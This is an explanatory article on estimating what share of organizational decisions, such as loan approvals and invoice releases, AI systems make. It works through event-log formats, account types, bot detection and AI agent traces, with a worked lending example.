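# Estimating the share of organizational decisions made by AI from decision logs and process mining

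## What counts as a decision made by AI

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies make many decisions about individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim, accept an invoice or issue a permit. Much of this work runs through software that logs each step with a timestamp. The AI share of an organization's decisions is the number made by AI divided by all decisions in a stated set, with a stated rule for counting those that also involved a person. Analysts can try to estimate this share from the logs with process mining, which the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst describes in *Process Mining* as a way for organizations to uncover their actual processes from the event data in their information systems.

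*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A firm that hands a decision to an AI system slightly reduces that need. Each handover may be sensible on its own, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight risks losing business to competitors that do not. Across many organizations, however, the handovers could leave people unable to steer institutions that still seem to work. To help track this process, one indicator the paper proposes is "the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems". It mentions this indicator only briefly, in part of a bullet point, and does not define "major" or "primarily" there.

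A high AI share would not by itself show that people had lost control. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the authority behind them. A lender that can switch off its credit model, for example, has delegated many decisions but lost little control. Permanent disempowerment would also require that people had no realistic way to regain influence. The share therefore measures delegation, which is one part of the concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale empirical study of disempowerment patterns, addresses the wider question, but it examined individual users' conversations with AI assistants rather than organizations' decisions.

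### Events, cases and decisions

An event log is a table in which each row records one thing that happened. *DIFF-ERO* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to predict how processes unfold, minimally defines an event as a triple (a, t, c), where a is the activity, t the time and c the identifier of a case. The case is the item moving through the process, such as a loan application, and its trace is the sequence of all events with its identifier, ordered by time.

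The triple of case, activity and timestamp does not record who acted. In *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025), too, these are the only mandatory fields, and the "resource" is optional. Some logs do include it. *Graph-based Event Log Repair* (2025) uses a log of loan applications at a Dutch financial institution, from submission to approval or rejection, in which a resource field identifies who carried out the step.

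An invented trace for one application might look like this:

| Time | Activity | Account | What the row records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Receive application | Web portal | Task |
| 09:02 | Fetch credit file | Data service | Task |
| 09:03 | Recommend refusal | Credit model | Recommendation |
| 11:40 | Confirm refusal | Clerk 17 | Decision |
| 11:41 | Send refusal letter | Mail service | Execution |

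A decision is a choice between at least two possible outcomes for a case, made under the organization's authority. Only the row at 11:40 qualifies. Fetching the credit file is a necessary task, but it does not determine whether the applicant gets the money. The application is still open at 09:03, and at 11:41 the mail service carries out a refusal that has already been made. Software performed four of the five rows, so an analyst who counted automated steps would call this case mostly automated, although a person was involved in its outcome.

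Automation researchers have long made similar distinctions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes how, in 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out that action. A computer can do every stage except choosing the action. In other cases, a model chooses the outcome while a clerk types in the applicant's details and posts the letter.

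Telling a recommendation from a decision is harder, because the same output can be either. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of recruitment software that proposes a candidate to hire. The proposal is a recommendation if people will evaluate it, but a decision if the organization applies it automatically.

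In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applied to a bank, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank, even if it had to give an explanation, would lack the information to do so.

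That ruling interprets one article of data protection law, and a statistician need not follow it. Counting both the score and the refusal as decisions would count the same loan twice. But the ruling does give a legal example in which the executor, the account that carried out the recorded step, differs from the decider, whoever settled the outcome. Economists draw a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what happens. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies it to firms that use AI, where a worker may be free to act on the AI's output or may have to pass it to a supervisor who holds formal authority. Clerk 17 has formal authority, but if the clerk confirms every recommendation unread, the model has real authority, and the log is the same as it would be if the clerk had reviewed each case and agreed.

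### People, fixed rules and AI models

Each step also has an actor type, which is a person, software following fixed rules, or an AI model. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto from university and industry researchers, divides actors in nearly the same way, but adds robots. Its other categories are human agents, software agents, whose program code runs without deliberation, and AI agents, which use AI models to deliberate. It uses "automation" only for carrying out predefined work exactly as specified, and "autonomy" for cases where an agent can choose how to act.

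Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, add a third endpoint, autonomous, to the older spectrum from manual to automated work, for work done by agentic AI. They classify a process by who executes each activity and, separately, by who orchestrates the process, or guides it from start to finish. For example, a detective may run an investigation while rule-based software searches criminal records and an AI agent handles digital evidence. An employee who registers an invoice is doing manual work even if a machine fills in the fields, because the employee remains the main actor.

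Dumas and colleagues define agentic AI as software that senses, decides and acts. An ordinary lender's credit model does not quite fit this definition, because it only turns an application into a probability of default, which other software then compares with a cut-off. But the weights it gives to factors such as income and missed payments come from past loans rather than hand-written rules. An estimate of the AI share should therefore count it as an AI model, whether or not anyone would call it an agent.

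The boundary of AI is less settled than the three labels suggest. The European Commission does not count software that runs only on human-defined rules as AI, but it does count expert systems, which reason from knowledge that human specialists have encoded. An elaborate underwriting engine could fall into either category. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, also exclude systems that improve or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression is a standard credit-scoring tool, but it is unclear from the passage whether a regression that scores borrowers counts as AI. An analyst has to choose how to classify such systems and record that choice.

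The automation rate and the share of decisions made by AI measure different things. A decision is automated if no person contributed to it, whatever kind of software determined the outcome. It is made by AI only if a model determined the outcome. A bank that moves cases from hand-written rules to a trained model raises its AI share without changing its automation rate. If it moves cases from clerks to hand-written rules, the automation rate rises but the number of AI decisions stays the same.

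Some would not call the output of a fixed rule a decision by software. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes this view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Its example is a business that settles in advance which payment cards it takes. The system that accepts or rejects each card only applies a choice a person has already made. The regulator contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software judges a would-be tenant on their rental history and behaviour, then allows or blocks the lease. On this view, most fixed-rule outcomes are decisions by whoever set the rule, so an analyst has a reason to count them separately from AI decisions and perhaps to leave them out of the denominator.

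### How much a person contributed

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and computers comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) presents its ten levels in adapted form. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. From level 7 upward it acts without asking. It always informs the human afterward at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and decides whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

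Ten levels are more than a count of decisions needs. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which applied the scale to software for exploring data, found only five of them in use. And the top four differ only in what the human learns after the outcome has taken effect, which cannot alter it. Four steps of human input are enough here:

| Human input | What a person did before the outcome took effect | Nearest Sheridan–Verplank levels |
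|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing on this case | 7 to 10, and 6 if the veto period runs out |
| Approval | Confirmed an outcome that software proposed | 5 |
| Review | Examined the case, with the power to change the proposed outcome | 5 |
| Own decision | Chose the outcome | 1 to 4, and 6 if the person vetoes |

Approval and review share a level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because in both cases the computer waits for a person to say yes. They differ in what the person does before saying it. Under the ICO's fairly demanding standard, to count as meaningfully involved, a person should assess the decision, take the relevant data into account, have the authority and discretion to change the result, and understand the system well enough to do so. All of this has to happen before the organization applies the decision to anyone. Designing the system or entering its data does not count.

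Spot checks also fail the regulator's test, because they leave some decisions unchecked. A count can be more exact by classifying each decision separately. If a supervisor examines one refusal in fifty before it goes out, that refusal counts as reviewed and the other forty-nine as having no human input.

Managers may not know whether their own processes leave decisions to AI. Keystone Law (2026), a British law firm, describes a report for which the ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment. The regulator concluded that many of those automating their recruitment were probably relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm, employers did not realize this. This is a reason to use records rather than managers' reports.

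### One lender, several AI shares

The formula itself is short:

AI share = decisions made by AI in the set during the period ÷ all decisions in the set during the period

The difficulty lies in filling it in. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 loan applications in the period under study, by four routes:

| How the outcome came about | Applications | Human input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5,500 | None |
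| AI model alone | 2,500 | None |
| Clerk approves an AI recommendation | 1,200 | Approval |
| Person decides | 800 | Own decision |

If only the model's unassisted decisions count as made by AI, the share is 2,500 out of 10,000, or 25%. If the clerks' approvals also count as AI decisions, the share is 3,700 out of 10,000, or 37%. Leaving the fixed-rule cases out of the denominator reduces it to 4,500, so the 2,500 unassisted decisions make up 56%. With both changes, the share is 3,700 out of 4,500, or 82%.

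| | All decisions (10,000) | Fixed-rule decisions left out (4,500) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (2,500) | 25% | 56% |
| AI alone, plus approvals (3,700) | 37% | 82% |

All four shares are counted correctly. Whether 25% or 37% is closer to the truth depends on what the clerks did with those 1,200 recommendations, and the choice of denominator depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how far AI has displaced human judgment could reasonably exclude the 5,500 rule-driven cases, which required no judgment when they were processed, and prefer 56%. But that figure can change even when the use of AI does not. If the lender wrote new rules to decide 400 of the 800 applications that people now decide, the denominator would fall to 4,100 and the share would rise to 61%. The 25% figure would not change, so it is the safer headline, provided the four counts appear beside it so that readers can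 calculate the other shares.

The analyst must also define the set of decisions and the period carefully. An application that arrives in December and is decided in January belongs to January, because the share counts decisions. If an applicant appeals and an officer overturns the refusal, the officer has made a second decision on the same case, and the analyst must say whether the set includes appeals. A long period can hide a change in the share. If applications arrived evenly over a year and the lender switched its model on at midyear, the 25% would be an average of 0% in the first half and 50% in the second. Every version of the share also gives a small overdraft the same weight as a large mortgage, unless the analyst weights decisions by importance.

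Fixed rules settled 5,500 cases and the model alone settled 2,500, so 80% of all cases had no human input. This share does not depend on which systems count as AI. If the lender's model were a logistic regression, and an analyst read the Commission's guidelines as excluding it, the AI share would drop to zero under all four versions, but 8,000 applicants would still have received a decision without prior human review.

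## How business event logs record who acted

Like the invented loan trace, real logs often have a column naming the account behind each step, but an account name does not by itself show whether a person, fixed rules or an AI model took the step. XES and OCEL 2.0, two published formats for exchanging event logs, have no standard field for this. Analysts usually have to infer it from what the business software records about its accounts, and they can mistake a good deal of software activity for human work.

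### XES: a name, a role and a group

XES (eXtensible Event Stream) is the older format. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued it as IEEE 1849-2016 and revised it in September 2023. An XES file has three levels: a log, which covers one process, the traces within it, and the events within each trace. All three can carry attributes, which are named values. The clerk's confirmation of the loan refusal might look like this:

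| Level | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Log | concept:name | Loan applications |
| Trace | concept:name | Application 4471 |
| Event | concept:name | Confirm refusal |
| Event | time:timestamp | 2 March 2026, 11:40 |
| Event | lifecycle:transition | complete |
| Event | org:resource | Clerk 17 |
| Event | org:role | Loan officer |
| Event | org:group | Consumer credit |

The word before each colon names an extension, a small published vocabulary that gives attributes an agreed meaning. In IEEE's *Draft Standard for XES* (2015), the organizational extension defines three attributes for events. The resource is the name or identifier of whatever triggered the event, the role is that resource's role in the organization, and the group is the unit it belongs to. All three hold free text, so the resource field can contain either "Clerk 17" or "Credit model". The draft recommends the extension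 for settings where human actors can cause events, which suggests it was intended mainly for recording people.

None of the draft's seven extensions has an attribute for actor type. The closest is in the lifecycle extension, which distinguishes "autoskip", when the system skips an activity, from "manualskip", when the user does, but this distinction applies only to skipped activities. Cost data might also show that a person was involved, since the draft's example splits an event's cost into labour and overhead, but only if the organization records costs for each event.

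The XES Working Group's *IEEE 1849-2016 XES Standard* (2016) warns that the published standard differs from its preprint, so details may have changed. The 2023 revision added the extensions the group had accepted since then. The XES Working Group's *XES Standard Extensions* describes five of these, which cover nested activities, the lifecycles of business artifacts, and technical data about running software, such as source-code locations, network traffic and processor use. Going by those descriptions, none of the five supplies an actor type.

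This gap matters even for companies that never produce an XES file. Wynn, van der Aalst and colleagues argue in *The IEEE XES Standard for Process Mining* that the standard's main contribution was its set of core concepts, on which most process-mining tools now agree, rather than its file format.

An organization can add the missing field itself. XES treats all extensions alike, whoever wrote them, so a lender could define an "actor type" attribute with the values person, fixed rules and AI model. It could also declare the attribute global, which requires every event in the log to include it. A global declaration includes a default value, which software must use if it later creates an event and has no other value for the attribute. A default of "person" would make events with an unknown actor look like human work, so "unknown" is the better choice.

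### OCEL 2.0: separate objects for the person, the rules and the model

An XES trace describes one case, and each of its events has one resource field, which is awkward for recording a decision in which a model, a clerk and a workflow system all played a part. OCEL 2.0, which a team at RWTH Aachen University released in October 2023, does not tie events to a single case. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) lets an event refer to any number of objects, such as orders, invoices, machines or workers. Each object has exactly one type.

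The link between an event and an object is a triple (e, q, o), where e is the event, o the object and q a qualifier describing the part the object played. The specification's example is a meeting, where a qualifier can distinguish the organizer from the other participants. The same device can separate the actors in a loan decision. In this made-up record, a single event, D1, has the type "Decide application" and the time 11:40:

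| Event | Qualifier | Object | Object type |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | concerned | Application 4471 | Loan application |
| D1 | recommended | Credit model 3.2 | AI model |
| D1 | approved | Clerk 17 | Person |
| D1 | executed | Loan workflow | Rule engine |

The object type gives the actor type, and the qualifier distinguishes the executor from whoever proposed or approved the outcome. An analyst could count D1 as one decision that AI recommended and a person approved, without guessing from names. The record still does not distinguish approval from review, because "approved" could describe either.

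An OCEL event has only one timestamp, so merging everything into one event loses the time of the model's recommendation, 09:03. Logging the recommendation and the approval as separate events would keep the gap of more than two and a half hours, but the analyst would then need to know that both belong to the same decision. A shared object, such as "Decision 88", could link them. *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (Fahland, Montali and colleagues, 2024) suggests artificial objects of this kind for grouping events.

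OCEL 2.0 permits such a record but does not require it. Its own worked example, a purchasing log, instead stores people's names as event attributes, and "Robot" appears in the same kind of field as Mike, Luke and Mario. Mario, an unethical employee, orders a notebook without proper approval. Sam, a financial controller, blocks payment of the invoice. Mario removes the block late that evening, and about three and a half weeks later Robot, a piece of software, pays. Mario determined that the company would pay, so anyone who assigned the outcome to the account on the last step would wrongly attribute an employee's fraud to automation.

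Object attributes in OCEL 2.0 can also change over time. The lender's rule engine could have a "cut-off score" attribute with a dated history, so an analyst could look up which cut-off applied at 11:40 on 2 March. But Berti and colleagues deliberately did not link changes in object attributes to events. A log could therefore show that refusals increased when the cut-off rose on 1 April, without showing who raised the cut-off.

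### OCED: a successor still in preparation

In 2021 the IEEE Task Force on Process Mining decided to design a successor to XES, called Object-Centric Event Data (OCED). According to Berti and colleagues, the working group had still not agreed on a design after a year and a half, partly because some requirements needed a more expressive format and others a simpler one. The Aachen team then released its own format, OCEL 2.0.

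The 2024 report by Fahland and colleagues sets out a core model that the competing proposals share, and stresses that the model is not yet a standard. It mentions a "user type" attribute with the values manual, RPA and automated. RPA, or robotic process automation, is software that operates other programs through their screens, as a person would. This attribute is closer to an actor-type field than anything in XES, but it only illustrates how attribute names and values fit together, and a log could comply with the model without it. It also has no value for AI, so an old matching rule and a trained model would both count as "automated".

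The qualifiers that the report suggests, such as CREATE, MODIFY and DELETE, are no more helpful, because they describe what an event did to an object, whereas estimating the AI share requires knowing what an actor contributed to the event. Existing tools may not preserve such detail anyway. Konekti, whose software prepares data for process mining, left out the suggested qualifiers and puts that information in the activity's name. It also advises users to start by linking each type of event to a single type of object. The four-line record of D1 would need some rearranging to pass through a tool built on those principles.

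The IEEE Task Force on Process Mining is now trying to turn this work into an official standard for passing events, objects and the relations between them from business systems to analysis tools. The scope was still open when its *OCED Working Group* announced a first community call for November 2025 to discuss what the standard must and must not include. It could include a field for actor type, but for now a company that wants one has to agree on it with whoever will read its logs.

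### Account types in business software

Most existing logs come from systems whose designers had other purposes in mind, but those systems do hold some information about their accounts. SAP, whose software many large companies use for purchasing and accounting, assigns every account a user type. Three of the types matter most here:

| SAP user type | Intended use | Likely actor |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog | One named person who logs in through the screens | A person |
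| System | Background jobs and communication between programs, with no login through the screens | Software |
| Service | A login through the screens that a larger group of people can share | A person, but not an identifiable one |

Transaction records generally contain the user name, while the account type is stored in a separate user record. The analyst can join the two by user name to get a first guess at the actor type for each step. The join should use a copy of the user records from the period of the log, because administrators change account types and remove the accounts of people who leave.

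An account's user type controls how the account may log in, which is only loosely related to how decisions are made under it. A system account might apply a rule written twenty years ago or post the output of a model built last month. Telling these cases apart requires an inventory of which programs run under which accounts. Without that inventory, analysts can use account types to estimate the automation rate but not the AI share.

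Where user records are unavailable, analysts may have to rely on account names to tell people from automated processes. The names make this distinction in a public purchasing log from a multinational paints and coatings company operating from the Netherlands, released for a contest to analyse how the company handled purchase orders. According to *BPI Challenge 2019*, the dataset's description, the log has 1,595,923 events in 251,734 cases, each case being one line of a purchase order. It lists 607 human users and 20 batch users, which are automated processes run by different systems. The publishers anonymized the names but kept the distinction, so a typical account is called user_002 or batch_06.

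The distinction is useful because people and software perform some of the same activities. For many orders, the company blocks an invoice until the goods arrive, and either a user or a regular batch process can remove the block. The activity has the same name in both cases, and only the account differs.

*Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay* (Porter, Masse and colleagues, 2019), an entry in the contest, tracks the spread of automation this way. For one vendor, batch accounts took over recording goods receipts in February 2018. For another, they began recording most invoices that August. For a third, people deleted about 4% of order lines soon after a batch process had created them, so account names can also reveal some human correction of automated work.

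### Where account names mislead

The first problem with the purchasing log is that many events don't name a user. The user field is sometimes empty or "NONE", and after removing the small number of cases with implausible dates, Porter and colleagues found "NONE" on 25% of events. If nothing else were known about those events, software's share of all events would be uncertain by 25 percentage points. Some of the blanks may be harmless, such as those on invoices that vendors created outside the company. Blanks are harder to dismiss on the events that clear an invoice for payment, where 4% of events have no user and these make up 7% of the value cleared.

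The human names are not entirely reliable either. One account, user_002, recorded about 10% of all events, or nearly 160,000 in just over a year. It was inactive on Mondays. If it worked the other four weekdays, it averaged about 700 events a day, or one every 40 seconds of an eight-hour shift. A person could reach that total by clearing invoices in bulk, a normal way to pay bills. But one click would then have settled many items, and the log doesn't show whether anyone looked at them individually.

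Other accounts with human names followed a timetable, with some creating purchase requisitions at midnight or 1 a.m. from Sunday to Thursday. This became much more common in September 2018, when several accounts specializing in this activity first appeared in the log. Porter and colleagues describe events on such a regular schedule as relatively rare, and their analysis of automation treats every "user" as manual and every "batch" as automated. This may have little effect on a total for the whole year but is more likely to distort a trend, since new automation under human names would look like an increase in human work.

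Errors also run the other way. When someone approves a record of services delivered, batch_06 typically turns it into a goods receipt. The batch account is the executor, but the approval came from elsewhere, as it did when Robot paid Mario's invoice. The common ways for an account to mislead are these:

| What happened | Account in the log | What settled the outcome | Error from trusting the account |
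|---|---|---|---|
| A robot worked through an employee's login | Employee | Software | Automation rate too low |
| A person started a batch job under their own name | Employee | Software, case by case | Automation rate too low |
| An employee pasted in an AI's answer | Employee | AI model, with the employee's approval | AI share too low, if approvals count |
| A batch account carried out a person's approval | Batch account | Person | Automation rate too high |
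| Several people, and perhaps a robot, shared a login | Shared account | Impossible to tell | Unknown |

RPA robots are especially hard to spot because they fill in the same screens as employees. If a company gives a robot an employee's existing login, the business system records the same activity under the same name as before. A batch job is less clear-cut because somebody chose to run it and may have chosen which invoices to include. That person made a decision about the batch, but had no input on any particular invoice unless they also looked at it.

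AI use leaves the least evidence when a person pastes a chatbot's answer into the system. Suppose that in 200 of the 800 loan applications that people at the imaginary lender appeared to decide for themselves, a clerk had asked a chatbot whether to lend and entered its answer. Under the rule that counts approvals as AI decisions, the true AI share would be 39% instead of 37%. The loan system's records would be the same either way, so account types and names could not reveal the difference. The chatbot's own logs might, if the company has them and can match them to cases.

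These errors do not necessarily cancel out. A purchasing department may look more automated than it is if its system posts many transactions automatically after a person approves them. An office where many software robots use employees' logins looks less automated than it is. An analyst needs to find out which arrangement is common in the organization before deciding whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

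### Detecting software from its behaviour

Some accounts with misleading names can be identified by their behaviour. *BPI Challenge 2018* (2018), the description of an earlier contest log with about 2.5 million events, notes that batch processing may be explicit in the log or may appear only as many actions by one user at around the same time. In the 2019 log, most human activity fell between about 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays, while batch accounts ran at all hours, including weekends.

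Simple rules based on these patterns would misclassify some actors. Some people who record invoices tend to work on Saturday mornings, and a rule that treated weekend activity as automated would mislabel their work. A rule that treated bursts as automated would correctly classify batch jobs, but it would also mislabel an employee who clears a month's invoices with one command. For estimating human input, a burst may still be more useful than the actor type, since nobody reviews several hundred invoices in the same second.

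Software researchers have measured the error rates of more elaborate bot detectors on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. For *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots in GitHub issue and PR comments*, Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2021) classified 5,000 accounts by hand and found 527 bots. Their model relied mainly on how repetitive an account's comments were. On the 40% of accounts kept for testing, it reached a recall of 0.98, averaged over bots and humans in proportion to their numbers, which means it misclassified roughly 40 of 2,000 accounts.

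Forty errors among 2,000 accounts is a low rate, but a test set of this size would contain only about 210 bots. A detector that labeled every account human would already be right about 89% of the time. Using account names does not solve the problem of telling bots from humans. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (Dey, Mousavi and colleagues, 2020) combines account names with the messages, files and projects attached to each code change. Given a random bot and a random human, its method would rank the bot as more bot-like about 90% of the time.

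Bot detectors would probably do worse on a purchasing or lending log. These logs usually contain no comments to compare, only activities, times and amounts, and a clerk who handles routine invoices can be as repetitive as a program. The GitHub methods also give each account one label, so they would mislabel some of the activity under a login that an employee uses in the morning and a bot uses at night. A bot may follow fixed rules or run an AI model, so even a perfect detector would give the automation rate but not the AI share.

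The error in an estimated share of decisions depends on how many events are misattributed, not on how many accounts are misclassified. Mislabelling user_002 would move a tenth of the purchasing log's events between people and software, while mislabelling an account with a dozen events would change almost nothing. Work is concentrated enough to make checking by hand practical. Porter and colleagues found that 112 of the 627 accounts performed 84% of the main purchasing steps in completed cases, such as creating order lines, recording receipts and clearing invoices. An analyst with access to the company could ask who or what operates each of those 112, starting with the busiest, and keep the statistical detector for the rest.

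## How the records of AI agents show who acted

When an AI agent works in a purchasing or lending system, the software that runs it can keep its own record, called an agent trace. The trace lists the agent's calls to an AI model, its use of tools and sometimes its messages. It can show that a model was involved when the business log shows only an employee's name. It usually shows much less about who asked for the work or whether anyone approved the result.

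### One task, from request to payment

Suppose Ana, an accounts clerk, asks an agent to check invoice 5512 and release it for payment if the goods match the order. The agent's software sends her request to a language model. The model cannot look anything up itself, so its reply names a tool, which is a function that the software can run in another system. The software runs the tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats these steps until the model has finished.

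| Time | Operation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:02 | invoke_agent | The agent started on Ana's request |
| 14:06:03 | chat | The model asked for the delivery record |
| 14:06:05 | execute_tool | The purchasing system returned the record |
| 14:06:06 | chat | The model asked to remove the payment block |
| 14:06:08 | execute_tool | The purchasing system removed the block |
| 14:06:09 | chat | The model wrote a reply to Ana |

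Each row in an agent's log is a span, the record of one operation with its start time and duration. A trace is the set of spans that share a trace identifier, and each span except the first points to the span that started it. In process mining, "trace" instead means the events of a single case. An agent that clears forty invoices in one run may therefore produce one agent trace covering forty cases.

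The model made the decision at 14:06:06, when it chose to release the invoice rather than leave it blocked. Ana started the task but had no input into that choice. If she had told the agent to release invoice 5512, she would have made the decision and the agent would only have carried it out. The last four rows could look the same in both cases, so an analyst may need the wording of her request to tell who decided.

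### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardizes how software reports its own activity. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists its fields for generative AI, including these:

| What the field identifies | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | gen_ai.agent.id, gen_ai.agent.name, gen_ai.agent.version | Invoice assistant, version 2.1 |
| Model | gen_ai.request.model, gen_ai.response.model | gpt-4 requested, gpt-4-0613 used |
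| Tool | gen_ai.tool.name, gen_ai.tool.call.id | remove_payment_block |
| Conversation | gen_ai.conversation.id | Ana's session with the agent |

Few of these fields are required. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every span for running an agent to name the operation and the model's provider. The agent's name and the model are required only when the software has them. Recording the messages is opt-in, partly because they may contain personal data. A company that keeps the default settings would therefore not record the wording of Ana's request.

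The conventions are also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Older software may still use older field names, such as gen_ai.system for what is now gen_ai.provider.name. An analyst who searches for only the current name would miss those records.

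### The missing person

The list that OpenTelemetry published before the move has no field for the person who started a task, the authority that person delegated or a human approval. Messages carry a role, which can be "user", but this marks a position in the conversation and does not identify anyone. A proposal on GitHub would add a field showing whether another agent started the agent, with the value "direct" if anything else did. "Direct" would cover both a scheduled job and a request from Ana, so the field would not establish that a person was involved.

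Approvals can still leave some evidence. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues, 2025) includes requests to a person among the tools an agent can use. If Ana's agent had to ask her before removing a block, the trace might contain a tool span called "ask_user" with the result "approved". An analyst can search for such spans, but each developer chooses what to call them. OpenTelemetry's evaluation fields can hold labels such as "pass" and "fail", which are easy to mistake for approvals. These fields record how an evaluator, which may be another program, scored the quality of a model's output.

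Researchers have designed more detailed records, though few of them fill this gap. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, divide an agent's activity into three kinds of record:

- Operational records cover the functions the agent runs, with their inputs, results and durations.
- Cognitive records hold prompts, answers and any plans or reasoning that the model writes out.
- Contextual records cover exchanges with databases, files and other outside systems.

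All three records include a timestamp, the agent's name, and trace and span identifiers. The cognitive record for invoice 5512 might contain Ana's request and the model's stated reason for the release, which would help an analyst work out who decided. But AgentTrace has no dedicated field for the person, the delegated authority or an approval, and the paper reports no test results.

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared 16 approaches to logging on ten criteria. They describe only three that record information about permissions. One, by Mishra and Sharad, intercepts requests at a gateway between agents and outside tools, and links each action to the delegation that authorized it. None of the ten criteria concerns human approval.

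*From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would include "which human or organizational authority allowed the action". In this scheme, an agent's recommendation could also depend on a manager's approval. The proposal comes closer than the other designs to recording what is needed to count human input, but the paper is a research agenda, with no working system or data.

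### Matching the trace to the business log

Even a complete trace is hard to use if the analyst cannot connect it to the business log. The two records of Ana's task have little in common:

| | Agent trace | Purchasing log |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Trace and tool-call identifiers | Invoice 5512 |
| Actor | Invoice assistant | Ana, if the agent used her login |
| Action | execute_tool, remove_payment_block | Remove payment block |
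| Time | 14:06:08 | 14:06 |

The tool call's arguments would normally include the invoice number, which would let the analyst match the call to the invoice's release. But OpenTelemetry warns that arguments may contain sensitive information, so a company may choose not to store them. The analyst then has to match on time and activity, which becomes guesswork when several agents release invoices in the same minute. If the release isn't matched to a call, it looks like Ana's own decision, and the estimated AI share is too low.

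An analyst who needs only a total can sometimes skip the matching. Suppose the log lists 620 payment blocks removed under employees' accounts in a month, and the traces show 310 successful calls to the removal tool, all made through employees' logins. Agents then made half of the removals, even if nobody can tell which ones. This works only if the traces cover every agent and the analyst excludes failed and repeated calls. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If a company kept a random tenth, about 31 of the 310 calls would remain. The analyst could multiply by ten to estimate the total, but could not link the missing calls to invoices.

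Counting removals also misses every invoice the agent decided not to release. Those decisions change nothing in the purchasing system, so they may appear only in the model's messages, if the company kept them.

### Ways to connect the records, and their costs

The simplest change is to give each agent its own account. The purchasing log would then show "Invoice assistant" instead of Ana, and nobody would need the trace to see that software removed the block. But the log would no longer show who asked the assistant to remove it. Separate accounts also create a security risk. Van Leeuwen (2026) points out in *On-Behalf-Of* that an agent that serves many people under its own identity holds all of their permissions combined. A junior clerk might get it to release an invoice that only a manager may release.

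Delegation records identify both the user and the agent. When the agent contacts the purchasing system, it presents a token, a digital credential that identifies Ana as the person whose authority it is using and the agent as the one acting. Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* contrasts this with copying the user's credential, which makes the user and the agent indistinguishable. If Ana's agent passes part of the job to another agent, nested tokens can preserve the whole chain, as Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* explains. IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), which is still a draft, would add fields for the operation the user authorized and the intent behind it.

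The trace can also include the same information. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for connecting agents on the Kubernetes computing platform, proposes passing identifiers for both the agent and the user who delegated authority. Either way, the business system has to store what it receives. A purchasing system with a single user field can store only one of the two identifiers unless the company modifies it.

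Delegating work to an agent also doesn't amount to approving each of its decisions. Ana might authorize the agent to handle all her invoices that day and look at none of them, as with a batch job started under her name. An analyst who treated her name as evidence of human input would overstate that input, perhaps by hundreds of decisions.

To link the trace directly to the purchasing log, the agent's software could create an identifier for each decision and write it to both. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend stable identities to link evidence collected at different points. The trace identifier alone would be too coarse, since one trace can cover forty invoices. The main drawback of a shared decision identifier is that it requires changing every business system in which agents act, and it cannot help with logs from before the change. It also shows only that two records concern the same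 decision, so someone must still record what any person contributed.

Labelling an agent's activity in the operating system requires no changes to the agent or the business software. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches small monitoring programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs read messages to the model just before encryption and replies just after decryption. Each new prompt gets a numbered label, which passes to any process the agent starts, any file it writes, and any program that later opens that file. A script that the agent writes at noon and a scheduler runs at midnight therefore remains linked to the original model call, a link that matching by time would miss.

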